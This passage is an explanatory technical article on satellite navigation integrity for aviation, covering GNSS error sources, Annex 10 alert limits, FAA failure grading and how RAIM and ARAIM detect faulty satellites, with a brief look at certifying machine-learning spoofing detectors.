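# Integrity requirements for satellite navigation in aircraft, and the barriers to certifying machine-learning detectors

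## How an aircraft finds its position from satellites, and how that position goes wrong

Satellite navigation finds a position by timing radio signals from satellites. Four systems cover the whole world: the American GPS, the European Galileo, the Russian GLONASS and the Chinese BeiDou. Engineers call them global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Aircraft use them en route and on the approach to landing, where they allow curved or steep flight paths and save small airports the cost of ground beacons.

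A pilot descending through cloud cannot easily tell when a satellite position is wrong, so aircraft navigation must have integrity as well as accuracy. Integrity is the trust that a crew can place in a position, and it includes a timely warning when they should not use it. Since the late 1980s, engineers have built monitors that give this warning, deriving them from models of how satellites and signals behave. Deliberate interference falls outside most of those models, and some researchers have turned to machine-learning detectors, which a computer fits to examples. Whether an authority could approve such a detector depends on what anyone can prove about it, which depends first on how satellite positions go wrong.

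### From signal to position

Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts a timed code, along with orbital data from which a receiver can calculate where the satellite was. The receiver notes when the code arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light. With a perfect clock it would get the distance. But receivers have cheap quartz clocks, and light covers 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a clock that is wrong by that much adds 300 metres to every measurement. What the receiver really has is a pseudorange, the measured distance to a satellite, which still contains the receiver's clock error:

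pseudorange = true distance + (speed of light × receiver clock error) + other errors

The receiver can still find its position because its clock error is the same for every satellite and so adds only one unknown. *The Navigation Solution*, a page of Penn State course notes, explains that the receiver has to solve for three coordinates and its own clock error. Each satellite supplies one equation, so solving for these four unknowns takes four satellites.

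An aircraft usually has more than four satellites in view. No single position fits all the pseudoranges exactly, because each has its own small error. The receiver therefore uses the least-squares solution, which is the position and clock error that minimize the sum of the squared mismatches. The mismatches that remain are called residuals. With exactly four satellites, the residuals are zero whatever the errors, because the receiver can always fit four unknowns to four pseudoranges. It needs at least a fifth satellite before the residuals can reveal an error.

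A receiver might use five satellites, one directly overhead and the others 30 degrees above the horizon to the north, east, south and west. If the northern pseudorange is 10 metres too long and the rest are perfect, the least-squares position is 5.8 metres too far south and 5 metres too high, with a residual of 2.5 metres on each of the four low satellites. These residuals reveal an error but not which of the four satellites caused it. If the overhead pseudorange is 10 metres too long instead, the position is 20 metres too low, but every residual is zero because all five pseudoranges are consistent with the wrong height. Extra satellites make it possible to check for errors, but how much the check detects depends on where the satellites are in the sky.

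### How geometry multiplies a range error

Satellite geometry matters just as much for small everyday errors. Engineers express its effect as a factor called dilution of precision (DOP). *Navigation Training Course 2023* (2023), a set of slides from the European Space Agency's ESA Academy, gives the position error as the DOP times the range error.

Sanz Subirana, Juan Zornoza and Hernández-Pajares (2011), in *Positioning Error*, give the calculation. Each satellite contributes one row to a matrix G:

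[cos el · sin az, cos el · cos az, sin el, 1]

Here el is the satellite's elevation above the horizon, az is its compass bearing, and the 1 stands for the clock. If the pseudorange errors are independent and have zero mean and the same standard deviation σ, the covariance matrix of the solution is σ²(GᵀG)⁻¹. The vertical DOP (VDOP) is the square root of the vertical diagonal entry of (GᵀG)⁻¹, and the horizontal DOP (HDOP) is the square root of the sum of the east and north diagonal entries. Anyone with an almanac, which gives the satellites' approximate orbits, can calculate both in advance for any place and time without taking measurements.

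For the five satellites above, HDOP is 1.15 and VDOP is 2.24. Raising the four low satellites from 30 to 60 degrees increases HDOP to 2.0 and VDOP to 8.3. With a typical range error of 3.6 metres, the typical vertical error grows from 8 metres to 30, even though the satellites and signals are no worse. The cause is in the last two columns of G. When every satellite is high, sin el is close to 1 for all of them, so climbing a metre changes all the pseudoranges by nearly the same amount. A clock error also changes them all equally, so the receiver can hardly distinguish the two. Satellites below the aircraft would resolve the ambiguity, but the Earth blocks their signals. Position fixes are therefore usually less accurate vertically than horizontally, which is a problem for landing.

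The 3.6-metre figure comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Standard* (2020), which sets out the performance civil users can expect from GPS. In it, the US government commits to a satellite range error of at most 7.0 metres for 95% of the time, equivalent to 3.6 metres root-mean-square. Copple (2026), in *Global Positioning System (GPS) Performance Quarterly Report 2 (April to June 2026)*, written for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, explains that the position limits combine this figure with an HDOP of 2.1 and a VDOP of 4.53. Multiplying gives about 7.6 metres horizontally and 16.3 vertically. Doubling these to cover 95% of cases gives values close to the limits for the worst site on Earth, 15 and 33 metres.

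### Errors, faults and interference

Every pseudorange contains ordinary errors. The largest usually comes from the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere that delays the signal. A single-frequency receiver corrects for the delay with a rough model that the satellites broadcast. The U.S. Department of Defense puts the remaining error at 9.8 metres in calm conditions and 19.6 metres in disturbed ones, at the 95% level. It can reach 100 metres or more, typically in the afternoon near the geomagnetic equator, when the satellite is low in the sky and a solar storm is under way. Because the delay depends on frequency, a dual-frequency receiver can measure most of it directly and remove it.

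The lower atmosphere adds 3.9 metres in the same error budget. Receiver noise adds 2.9 metres, and multipath, meaning signals that arrive late after reflecting off nearby surfaces, adds 2.4 metres. These three figures are for receivers of the mid-1980s, so they are best treated as rough upper estimates.

Recent measurements look better. Copple analysed about 80 million range measurements from the spring of 2026, nearly all from one receiver in Nottingham. The error was within 2.46 metres for 95% of them, and the largest was 8.70 metres. On every day of the quarter, the position was accurate to within 5 metres horizontally and 12 metres vertically for 95% of the time, even though geomagnetic activity reached storm level on six days. But Nottingham is far from the geomagnetic equator, so a receiver there avoids the worst ionospheric effects.

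Satellite faults are rare but can cause much larger errors than usual. An atomic clock can drift, making the range error grow steadily. A thruster can fire and push the satellite off the orbit it is broadcasting. Ground controllers can upload bad data, or the equipment that generates the code can malfunction and distort the signal. For each kind of failure, the U.S. Department of Defense records whether it has a symptom that a receiver can detect. A lost signal or a garbled message is detectable, but when a clock drifts or an orbit shifts, the signal looks healthy and the measured distance is wrong. Detecting these faults requires comparing the satellite's signal with those of other satellites, or checking it at a receiver whose location is known.

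The standard allows each satellite a probability of 1 in 100,000 per hour of a range error beyond tolerance with no timely alert, or about three such faults a year across 32 satellites. Half of them should end within an hour, but one may last as long as six, because controllers cannot always send a satellite a command, although they can monitor all of them continuously. Copple found no such fault in the quarter. At the full permitted rate, 0.66 faults would be expected in a quarter and about half of all quarters would have none, so one quarter without a fault is only weak evidence about the true rate.

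Interference comes from other transmitters and includes jamming, which drowns out satellite signals, and spoofing, which replaces them with false ones. The American standard covers the satellites and their control stations, but excludes interference power at the receiver, multipath and leftover atmospheric delay. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, reorganised its manual's chapter on vulnerability to separate interference from atmospheric effects and added a good deal on jamming and spoofing, according to its *DOC 9849 GNSS Manual Update Summary*.

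It is sensible to treat ionospheric errors and clock failures separately from deliberate false signals. The ionosphere varies with the sun, and engineers can use years of records to estimate how often satellite clocks fail. Past attacks are a less reliable guide to future ones, because an attacker chooses the time, the place and the false signal, and can change them.

### Detectors and their two mistakes

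A crew's warning can come from three places, which Inside GNSS's *Integrity for Aviation*, an article in a trade magazine, describes:

- The receiver itself compares redundant satellites with one another, a technique called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).
- A satellite-based augmentation system (SBAS) watches the signals from ground stations across a region and sends corrections and integrity data through geostationary satellites.
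- A ground-based augmentation system (GBAS) does similar work at one airport and transmits straight to the aircraft nearby.

All of them rely on detectors. A detector computes a number from the signals, such as the size of the residuals, and warns when the number passes a threshold. It can fail to warn of a real fault or attack, which is a missed detection, or warn when there is none, which is a false alert. False alerts also do harm, because they take away a good position, perhaps halfway down an approach, and crews who get many of them learn to ignore the warning.

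Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose the number the detector checks averages zero when there is no fault, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and a fault adds 5 to it. The detector warns when the number is further from zero than the threshold.

| Threshold | False alerts, per test | Missed detections of this fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.13% |
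| 3 | 0.27% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 16% |
| 4.42 | 0.001% | 28% |

If the detector ran once a second and each second's noise were independent, a threshold of 3 would produce a false alert about every six minutes. A threshold of 4.42 would produce one about every 28 hours, but the detector would miss more than a quarter of these faults. No threshold makes both false alerts and missed detections rare for a fault of this size. An engineer has to reduce the noise, compute a quantity that better distinguishes faults from noise, or accept that the detector can reliably catch only larger faults.

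Designers usually fix the false alert and missed detection rates, then calculate the smallest fault the test can detect at those rates. In the RAIM calculations for Nottingham, Copple allowed a false alert probability of 1 in 100,000 and a missed detection probability of 1 in 1,000. In the simple test above, the first figure requires a threshold of 4.42 standard deviations, and the second requires the fault to exceed that threshold by another 3.09. The smallest fault that meets both requirements is therefore about 7.5 standard deviations. The designer must then show that smaller faults, which the test will miss more often, do not cause serious position errors.

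All these percentages come from the formula for the normal curve. They are accurate only if real noise still follows that curve four or five standard deviations from the mean, where there are few measurements to check it against.

### Detectors fitted to examples

A spoofed signal may differ from a true one in many slight ways at once. It's hard to know in advance which of them matter, so there may be no good formula for detecting spoofing. A learned detector is instead built from training data, which here means recordings that someone has labelled as clean or spoofed. A computer adjusts the settings of a mathematical function, sometimes millions of them, until the function's output matches the labels as closely as possible. The result is a classifier, a rule that assigns each new recording to one of the two classes.

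Most classifiers first produce a score, which is higher the more the input resembles the spoofed examples, and then give a warning if the score exceeds a threshold. A learned detector can therefore make the same two mistakes as any other detector, false alarms and missed detections, and raising the threshold makes the first less common but the second more common.

Developers estimate a classifier's error rates by counting its mistakes, rather than calculating them from a normal curve. Because a classifier can do very well on its training data by memorising it, they test the finished classifier on recordings kept out of training, called held-out test data. If it misses 3 of 1,000 held-out attacks, the estimated probability of missed detection is 0.3%. This estimate applies only to attacks like those that happened to be recorded.

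Aviation's integrity requirement limits the probability of a dangerous position error without a timely warning to about one in ten million, per hour or per approach. Can a rule fitted to examples meet such a requirement?

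## What aviation requires of a satellite position

ICAO sets the requirements in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, and member states copy them into their own regulations. The requirements cover the accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability of a position. The figure of one in ten million is an integrity requirement, and it means little without specifying how large an error counts as dangerous and how late a warning may come.

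### Four properties of a position

Accuracy is the error that a position must stay within 95% of the time. An accuracy of 16 metres therefore allows errors of any size the other 5% of the time.

Integrity, the trust that a crew can place in a position, concerns large position errors. Two limits make it measurable. The alert limit is the largest position error an operation tolerates without a warning. The time-to-alert is the longest allowed delay between the error exceeding that limit and the warning. The integrity risk is the probability that the position error exceeds the alert limit without a warning within the time-to-alert. A large error with a timely warning does not count towards this risk, nor does a 30-metre error without a warning if the alert limit is 35 metres.

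Continuity is the probability that a service available at the start of an operation stays available until the operation ends. If guidance disappears halfway down an approach, the crew usually has to climb away and start again. Availability is the fraction of time when all the other requirements are met. At 99% availability, the service is unavailable for about 88 hours a year, and at 99.999% for about five minutes.

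A receiver can do well on one of these requirements and badly on another. A receiver that is right to within 5 metres nearly all the time, but once a month puts the aircraft two kilometres off course without a warning, has excellent accuracy but very poor integrity. One that raised an alarm every ten minutes might have very good integrity, but the alarms would force crews to abandon most approaches.

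### The limits for each phase of flight

The figures below come from *CAR-ANS Part 6* (2023), the version of Annex 10 published by CAAP, the Philippine aviation authority. H stands for horizontal and V for vertical. Annex 10 expresses integrity and continuity as probabilities of success, such as 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the table lists them as risks of failure.

| Operation | Accuracy (95%) | Alert limit | Time-to-alert | Integrity risk | Continuity risk |
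|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route | H 3.7 km | H 7.4 km over oceans and quiet continental areas, 3.7 km over other land | 5 min | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| En route and terminal (near an airport) | H 0.74 km | H 1.85 km | 15 s | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Non-precision approach (no vertical guidance) | H 220 m | H 556 m | 10 s | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |
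| Approach with vertical guidance, APV-I | H 16 m, V 20 m | H 40 m, V 50 m | 10 s | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 s |
| Approach with vertical guidance, APV-II | H 16 m, V 8 m | H 40 m, V 20 m | 6 s | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 s |
| Category I precision approach | H 16 m, V 4 to 6 m | H 40 m, V 10 to 35 m | 6 s | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 s |

Availability ranges from 99% to 99.999% in every row. According to CAAP, 99% is the minimum for a system to be practical, but it is too low for satellites to replace other navigation aids. En route, 99.999% is enough for satellites to be the only aid. The continuity ranges similarly run from the loosest value, for quiet airspace, to the strictest, for busy, complex airspace.

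These figures include changes to Annex 10 up to Amendment 92. Amendment 95, which ICAO set to apply from 26 November 2026, mainly concerns the definition of area navigation (flying any desired path instead of from beacon to beacon). *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I* (2026), from Fiji's aviation authority (CAAF), still refers to the same table of requirements.

Between oceanic flight and a runway approach, the horizontal alert limit shrinks by a factor of 185 and the time-to-alert by a factor of 50. The allowed integrity risk changes little in number, from one in ten million to one in five million, but the first applies per hour of cruising flight and the second per approach. If an approach takes two and a half minutes, its limit is equivalent to nearly 50 times the hourly rate allowed in cruise, but the aircraft is exposed to that rate only for those few minutes.

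GPS alone meets most of the accuracy requirements in the table but does not meet the integrity requirements. The U.S. Department of Defense allows each satellite a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour of a fault without a timely alert. For a receiver using ten satellites, this adds up to about 1 in 10,000 per hour, a thousand times higher than aviation permits. A cautious designer assumes that every such fault would push the position error past the alert limit, although some would not, and so needs a monitor that misses no more than one fault in a thousand. Copple used this missed detection probability in the RAIM calculations for Nottingham.

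The table describes the signals from satellites and augmentation systems, as received by equipment without faults. CAAP's *Amendment to Philippine Civil Aviation Regulations* (2020) explains that this faultless receiver serves only to define the performance of the other parts of the system. A real receiver can fail and either stop giving a position or give a wrong one, and the table covers neither event. Annex 10 also requires this performance only when interference stays within defined levels, so the requirement does not cover a jammer that exceeds them.

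### Below 200 feet

The table ends with Category I, where the crew must see the runway by a decision height of 200 feet (61 metres) or climb away. Category II and III approaches go lower, and some Category III approaches end in an automatic landing in fog.

The table has no separate row for Category II or III. A system for these categories must meet the table's requirements and a further set of detailed requirements in a technical appendix. Before Amendment 91, which ICAO (2018) adopted in March of that year, there was only a note that these further requirements were under review. The new requirements concern GBAS, the augmentation system at the airport, and pair functions of the ground station with matching functions in the aircraft. For automatic landing and roll-out, the station's data must also reach aircraft along the whole runway, down to 3.7 metres above the surface.

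The success of an automatic landing depends on where the wheels touch down, which is affected by the autopilot, the wind and the aircraft as well as the position error. A single alert limit for the position is therefore not enough to establish whether the landing is safe.

### One approach, six outcomes

LPV-200 is the most demanding approach that many aircraft fly with SBAS. LPV stands for "localizer performance with vertical guidance", and 200 is the decision height in feet. A localizer is the radio beam that keeps an aircraft in line with the runway in a conventional instrument landing system. Annex 10 has no row for LPV-200, but the requirements match its Category I row at the loosest vertical limit: 40 metres horizontally, 35 metres vertically, six seconds to alert, and an integrity risk of two in ten million per approach.

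Where the correct path is 200 feet above the runway, an aircraft 35 metres too low would be at about 85 feet. An airliner descending at 3 degrees and 140 knots would lose another 23 metres during the six seconds allowed for the alert. By then, its crew should either have the runway in sight or be climbing away, and they also have a barometric altimeter, which measures height from air pressure. Still, Annex 10 understandably permits a Category I vertical limit above 10 metres only after a safety analysis of the specific system. The accuracy and integrity requirements alone would permit a 30-metre error without an alert up to 5% of the time.

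Because the receiver cannot measure its true position error, it computes a bound on that error, called the protection level, and compares it with the 35-metre alert limit. The next two sections describe how the protection level is computed. The crew may use the guidance only if the protection level is below the alert limit.

Suppose the horizontal figures are fine and the vertical protection level is either 28 or 38 metres. What happens then depends on the true vertical error:

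| Protection level | True error | May the crew use the guidance? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 m | 10 m | Yes | Safe. The bound holds. |
| 28 m | 31 m | Yes | Misleading. The bound is wrong, but the error is still within the alert limit. |
| 28 m | 40 m | Yes | Hazardously misleading, unless a warning comes within six seconds. |
| 38 m | 10 m | No | Unavailable, although the position was good enough. |
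| 38 m | 36 m | No | Unavailable, and rightly so. |
| 38 m | 45 m | No | Unavailable. The bound is wrong again, but the crew is not relying on it for this approach. |

Only the third case counts toward the allowance of two in ten million. The second should still concern engineers, because a bound that fails at 31 metres could fail at 40 on another day. The fourth is likely to be the most common of the three unavailable cases, since a protection level has to cover very rare errors and the actual error is usually far smaller.

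"Unavailable" always refers to a particular operation. An aircraft with a vertical protection level of 38 metres cannot fly LPV-200, but it meets the 50-metre limit for APV-I and might be able to use an approach with a higher decision height. CAAP states the general rule that an SBAS receiver may use the signal whenever both protection levels are below the alert limits for the intended operation, even outside the provider's declared service area.

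If the protection level is already 38 metres before the approach begins, the crew makes another plan. If it rises from 28 to 38 metres during the descent, the crew loses guidance partway through the approach, which counts as a loss of continuity.

### Risk for each aircraft

Suppose an augmentation system fails hazardously once in a billion approaches when the ionosphere is calm, and once in 100,000 during a severe solar storm. If such storms are present 1% of the time, the average risk is about one in ten million per approach, half the permitted level. But every aircraft that lands during a storm faces a risk 50 times the limit, and because a storm covers a wide region, many aircraft would be exposed at the same time.

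This is why designers of integrity monitors usually work with the risk to a specific user in specific conditions instead of the average over all users and days. Annex 10 makes a similar distinction. For the last three rows of the table, its integrity requirement applies "in any approach", but its continuity requirement is an average over time.

SLCAA's *Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Regulations Part 10A* (2024), another national version of Annex 10, requires an SBAS to meet the accuracy, continuity and availability requirements within its declared service area. It must meet the integrity requirement throughout its coverage area, which is everywhere its satellites' broadcasts reach and can be much larger. An aircraft far from the ground stations may have no usable service, but it must not receive one that appears usable and has a false error bound.

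The error bound must also account for the current satellite geometry. In the earlier five-satellite example, raising four satellites from 30 to 60 degrees nearly quadrupled the vertical error. A bound suited to the average geometry would be far too small for a crew with the poor geometry in that example, so each receiver calculates its protection level from the satellites it is using.

Designers limit how far they apply this principle, because no system would pass under the worst conditions anyone could imagine. They still count the rarity of satellite faults in a system's favour, because a clock failure is a random event that a crew cannot foresee, and they also treat receiver noise as random. When a condition persists and somebody could have recognised it, such as a storm or poor geometry, they assume the worst case they find credible rather than average it with better conditions.

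The weak point of this approach is that engineers must judge what counts as "credible". For the ionosphere, they can look at decades of storms and add a margin, though a storm that exceeded the margin would break the guarantee. The worst credible case is much less clear for spoofing, because whoever builds the transmitter can also study the monitor.

### Why integrity and continuity pull against each other

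Any measure that makes a receiver quicker to flag its position as unreliable also makes it more likely to interrupt an approach that could have continued safely.

With a threshold of 3 standard deviations, the detector from the previous section misses only 2.3% of faults that add 5 to its test value, but it also gives a false alert in 0.27% of tests. If it ran one independent test every 15 seconds, it would interrupt about one in 37 fault-free approaches of two and a half minutes.

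Annex 10 allows a continuity risk of 8 in a million per 15 seconds, or about one interruption in 12,500 such approaches. Real failures also count against that allowance. If half of it is reserved for false alerts, the detector's threshold must rise to 4.6 standard deviations, and it misses about 35% of the same faults.

Over a two-and-a-half-minute approach, ICAO's Annex 10 allows a continuity failure, which interrupts the approach, to be 400 times as likely as an integrity failure, which dangerously misleads the crew. ICAO still limits interruptions because a missed approach gives the crew a lot to do in a short time close to the ground, sometimes among mountains or other traffic.

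Protection levels involve the same trade-off. An SBAS provider that is unsure how large the remaining errors are can broadcast a larger estimate, which makes the bound safer. Protection levels grow in proportion if all the error estimates do, so raising the estimates by just over 25% would take a protection level of 28 metres past the 35-metre limit. CAAP describes choosing estimates that meet the integrity requirement without hurting availability as one of an SBAS provider's most challenging tasks.

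Besides reducing the noise, a designer can ease the conflict by having the receiver exclude a faulty satellite and keep using the rest. This can replace an interruption with a brief change in the calculation, but only if enough other satellites are in view and the receiver can identify the faulty one.

### How the FAA grades the failures

The Annex 10 table assumes a faultless receiver, so other documents must cover the equipment. In the United States the main public text is Advisory Circular (AC) 20-138D, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for those seeking approval to install navigation equipment. A revision, AC 20-138E, is in work, according to the *FAA PMC Report June 2026* (2026) from RTCA, the organisation that writes American avionics standards.

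The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Positioning and Navigation Systems* (2016), the circular's second update, distinguishes loss of navigation from misleading information, which it defines as position errors that the crew is not alerted to. It grades the typical effect of each on the aircraft as no effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major failure significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload. A hazardous failure does so to a large degree and may seriously injure or kill some of the people on board. A catastrophic failure usually means losing the aircraft.

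The last column below gives the design assurance level that normally follows from the worse of the two grades. These levels run from A (strictest) to E and set how rigorously a company must develop software or hardware. Usually, a catastrophic effect requires level A, a hazardous effect B, a major effect C, a minor effect D, and no effect E.

| Use of the guidance | Loss | Misleading information | Usual level |
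|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory vertical guidance | No effect | Minor | D |
| En route, terminal, and approach with lateral guidance only (LNAV) | Major | Major | C |
| Approach with less precise vertical guidance (LNAV/VNAV) | Major | Major | C |
| SBAS approach with precise lateral guidance (LP), or with vertical guidance as well (LPV) | Major | Hazardous | B |
| GBAS approach (GLS) | Major | Hazardous | B |

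Loss of guidance is classified as major in every row except the first, where the vertical guidance is only an aid and the crew must check altitude restrictions on the barometric altimeter. It is still only major on an LPV approach, because the crew knows the guidance is lost and can climb away. Misleading information is classified as hazardous on the precise approaches, because a crew close to the ground may have no reason to climb away until it is too late.

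In the LPV-200 example, "hazardous" described an event, a position error beyond the alert limit with no warning, but the FAA uses the word for the severity of the consequences. During an ocean crossing, a receiver could give a hazardously misleading position, several kilometres off, and the FAA would still typically classify the effect as major rather than hazardous.

The grades are also only typical values. The FAA notes that losing satellite navigation could be a major failure on an aircraft with no other navigation system, but a minor one on an aircraft with a suitable alternative. Each applicant has to complete a safety assessment of the installation. For large aeroplanes, the usual limits are about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour for a major failure and 1 in 10 million for a hazardous one.

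A design assurance level sets how strictly software must be developed and checked, based on how much harm a mistake could do, rather than stating a probability of failure. An engineer can estimate how often a component will break from records of similar components. But a programming mistake is present from the first flight and causes trouble whenever particular inputs occur. Nobody has a dependable way to calculate how often that will be, so the levels prescribe work such as reviews, tests and tracing each piece of code to a requirement. Whether this work makes sense for a trained model is discussed later, with the approval rules.

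If a detector protecting an LPV approach misses an attack, the crew may be left with misleading guidance, which is classed as hazardous. If it gives a false alert and the aircraft discards a good position, the aircraft loses guidance, which is classed as major. Taken alone, the missed attack points to level B.

The required software level may be lower if other functions provide some of the protection. The FAA may approve a navigation function whose failure would be hazardous with level C software in the flight management system, the computer that manages the aircraft's route. It suggests that this could help designs containing independent functions. The functions must be truly independent, because two checks that rely on the same false satellite signals can fail together.

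## How the receiver checks satellites against one another

An aircraft far from any ground station has to detect satellite faults by itself. RAIM does this using satellites beyond the four that a position fix requires. Hundreds of thousands of aircraft have used it for horizontal guidance since the mid-1990s, according to *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026). RAIM's planned successor, advanced RAIM (ARAIM), combines several constellations and two frequencies, and its developers want it to provide vertical guidance as well.

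### Testing the residuals

Classical RAIM starts from the residuals, the mismatches that remain after the least-squares fit. Let y be the list of pseudoranges, each less the value expected at a rough first position, and let G be the geometry matrix from the first section. The residuals are

r = y − G(GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀy

The receiver squares the residuals, adds them up and divides by σ², the variance of the pseudorange errors. If there is no fault and the errors are normally distributed, this test statistic follows a chi-square distribution with n − 4 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of satellites. That is the distribution of a sum of n − 4 squared standard normal variables. Four degrees of freedom are lost because the receiver has already fitted four unknowns. The designer sets the threshold so that noise alone exceeds it no more often than the allowed false alert rate.

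With five satellites, one degree of freedom remains, so the square root of the statistic behaves like the simple detector in the first section. A false alert probability of 1 in 100,000 again gives a threshold of 4.42 standard deviations.

In the earlier five-satellite example, a 10-metre error in the northern pseudorange left a residual of 2.5 metres on each of the four low satellites. The test statistic, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, is 5 metres, half the size of the fault. The U.S. Department of Defense's error budget for calm conditions gives a combined σ of about 6.7 metres, which puts the threshold at about 30 metres. A 60-metre fault raises the statistic just to the threshold, so noise would leave it undetected half the time. A missed-detection rate of 1 in 1,000 requires the statistic to be 3.09 standard deviations above the threshold, which takes a fault of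 about 100 metres.

A fault that large on the northern satellite moves the position 58 metres horizontally. This is roughly the horizontal protection level (HPL), since RAIM would nearly always catch anything worse. The general formula is

HPL = slope_max × d × σ

Here d is the smallest fault the test can reliably detect, measured in standard deviations of the test, and is 7.51 in this case. A satellite's slope is the horizontal error that a fault on it produces, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared residuals from that fault. The northern satellite's slope is 5.8 / 5, or about 1.15. The satellite with the steepest slope determines the protection level, because a fault on it produces the largest horizontal error for a given size of residuals. The formula ignores ordinary noise in the position, which adds several metres.

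An HPL of 58 metres is small enough for a non-precision approach, where the alert limit is 556 metres, but too large for an LPV approach, where the limit is 40 metres. A fault on the overhead satellite leaves no residual, so its vertical slope is infinite and this geometry has no vertical protection level.

The slopes depend only on where the satellites are, so a crew can check before departure whether RAIM will work at the destination. Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?* (2026), part of an avionics manual, tells pilots to fly the missed approach if RAIM is unavailable when they cross the final approach fix, where the last descent begins.

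### Why missing one fault in a thousand is enough

A monitor may miss one fault in a thousand and still meet a requirement of one in ten million, because faults are themselves rare:

integrity risk = P_fault × P_md

P_fault is the probability that any satellite in use has a fault, and P_md is the probability that the monitor misses it. For the ten-satellite receiver in the previous section, P_fault is about 10⁻⁴ per hour, and a P_md of 10⁻³ brings the risk down to 10⁻⁷ per hour. An older table of GPS integrity figures from SatSleuth lists both quantities, as a required fault detection rate of 99.9% and an assumed GPS fault probability of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per hour.

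This makes it practical to demonstrate the requirement without observing enough flights to measure a one-in-ten-million event. Satellite records support the fault rate, and a simulation of thousands of faults can support the missed detection probability.

The probability of missed detection, P_md, has to apply to the worst size of fault. A monitor detects a 5-kilometre error every time, so averaging over all fault sizes would make the monitor look better than it is. The fault probability, P_fault, also has to count faults that began earlier and are still present. In *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM*, Walter, Blanch and colleagues (2019) multiply the hourly fault rate by the mean time it takes to notify users. If the mean time is one hour, the probability equals the hourly rate numerically, but if it is ten hours, the probability is ten times as high.

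The calculation also leaves out simultaneous faults. Ten satellites form 45 pairs, so if each satellite has a 10⁻⁵ chance of being faulty, the chance that two are faulty at once is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is small enough to ignore. Thirty satellites form 435 pairs, which raises the chance to about 4.4 × 10⁻⁸, nearly half the allowance.

### Excluding the faulty satellite

To keep providing guidance after detecting a fault, the receiver leaves out one satellite at a time and repeats the test on the rest. If the rest agree only when a particular satellite is left out, that satellite is probably faulty.

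Garmin gives the minimum as five satellites for detecting a fault and six for excluding the faulty satellite. With five, removing any one leaves four, which always fit perfectly, so the receiver can't identify the faulty one. With six, removing one leaves five, which gives the receiver one degree of freedom to test whether the remaining satellites agree.

Noise can still lead the receiver to exclude a good satellite and keep the bad one. *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (2021) describes how exclusion reduces the risk of losing guidance but adds some integrity risk through wrong exclusions. A designer therefore has to reserve part of the integrity budget for wrong exclusions, which makes the protection level larger.

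A receiver could do without exclusion on a vertically guided approach, but not en route. The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), a joint European and American group, calculated the chance of a new fault among 30 satellites in two constellations. Over 15 seconds of an approach, the chance is about 2 in a million, which is within the continuity allowance of 8 in a million even if every fault interrupts the approach. Over an hour en route, it is about 5 in 10,000, which exceeds even the loosest en-route continuity limit.

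### Why RAIM needed replacing

Adding satellites from other constellations improves the geometry but undermines the assumption that only one can fail at a time. It also introduces a kind of fault that classical RAIM does not cover. *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter hosted by Stanford University, distinguishes narrow faults, which affect satellites independently, from wide faults, in which one cause affects several satellites of a constellation. A drifting clock is a narrow fault, while a control centre could cause a wide one by sending all its satellites bad data on the Earth's orientation.

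Wide faults are dangerous because the wrong pseudoranges may agree with one another. In the worst case, they fit a shifted position perfectly and leave no residuals, as a spoofer's signals can. A GPS-only receiver cannot detect such an error by comparing satellites, but one that also receives Galileo can compare the two constellations, provided they don't fail together.

Vertical guidance also requires a more detailed safety analysis for approval, because the FAA typically grades misleading information as hazardous for an LPV approach but as major for the operations that RAIM supports. For vertical guidance, Walter and colleagues reject the assumption that GPS has no wide faults. They accept it for horizontal ARAIM because RAIM has used it for over 20 years and regulators allow arguments from similar systems for major failures.

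### Solution separation with one unknown

ARAIM's reference method is solution separation. The receiver computes one position from all the satellites and others that each leave out a different set of possibly faulty satellites, then checks how far apart the positions are.

An example with one unknown shows how this produces a protection level. Five instruments measure the same height, each with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 metre, and one has a fault that adds 10 metres. The fault shifts the average of all five by 2 metres but doesn't affect the average of the other four, so the two averages should differ by about 2 metres.

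Without a fault, the full average has a variance of 1/5 and the four-instrument average a variance of 1/4. Both averages include the same four readings, so much of the noise cancels in their difference, which has a variance of 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20 and a standard deviation of 0.22 metres. A threshold at five standard deviations is therefore 1.12 metres. Leaving out the faulty instrument changes the average by well over this threshold, while leaving out a good one changes it by only 0.5 metres, from 2 to 2.5.

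A threshold of five standard deviations keeps false alerts rare. Noise exceeds it in either direction about 6 times in 10 million, so five such tests together produce at most about 3 false alerts in a million.

The protection level depends on how large the error of the full average could be when no test has raised an alert. That error is at most the distance between the full average and the four-instrument average, plus the error of the four-instrument average. With no alert, the distance is at most 1.12 metres. If the missing instrument is the faulty one, the other four contain only ordinary noise, and the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. This error exceeds 3.09 × 0.5 = 1.55 metres in a given direction once in 1,000 times. Allowing a 1-in-1,000 chance of a miss, the bound is therefore 1.12 + 1.55, or about 2.7 metres.

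The calculation no longer depends on the size of the fault, so the engineer doesn't have to guess how large faults tend to be. A 2-metre fault might pass the test and a 10-metre fault almost certainly wouldn't, but the same bound covers both.

### The integrity equation

A real receiver has to do this for many possible faults at once. The ground supplies it with the data below. The last column shows values from a worked example by the WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup.

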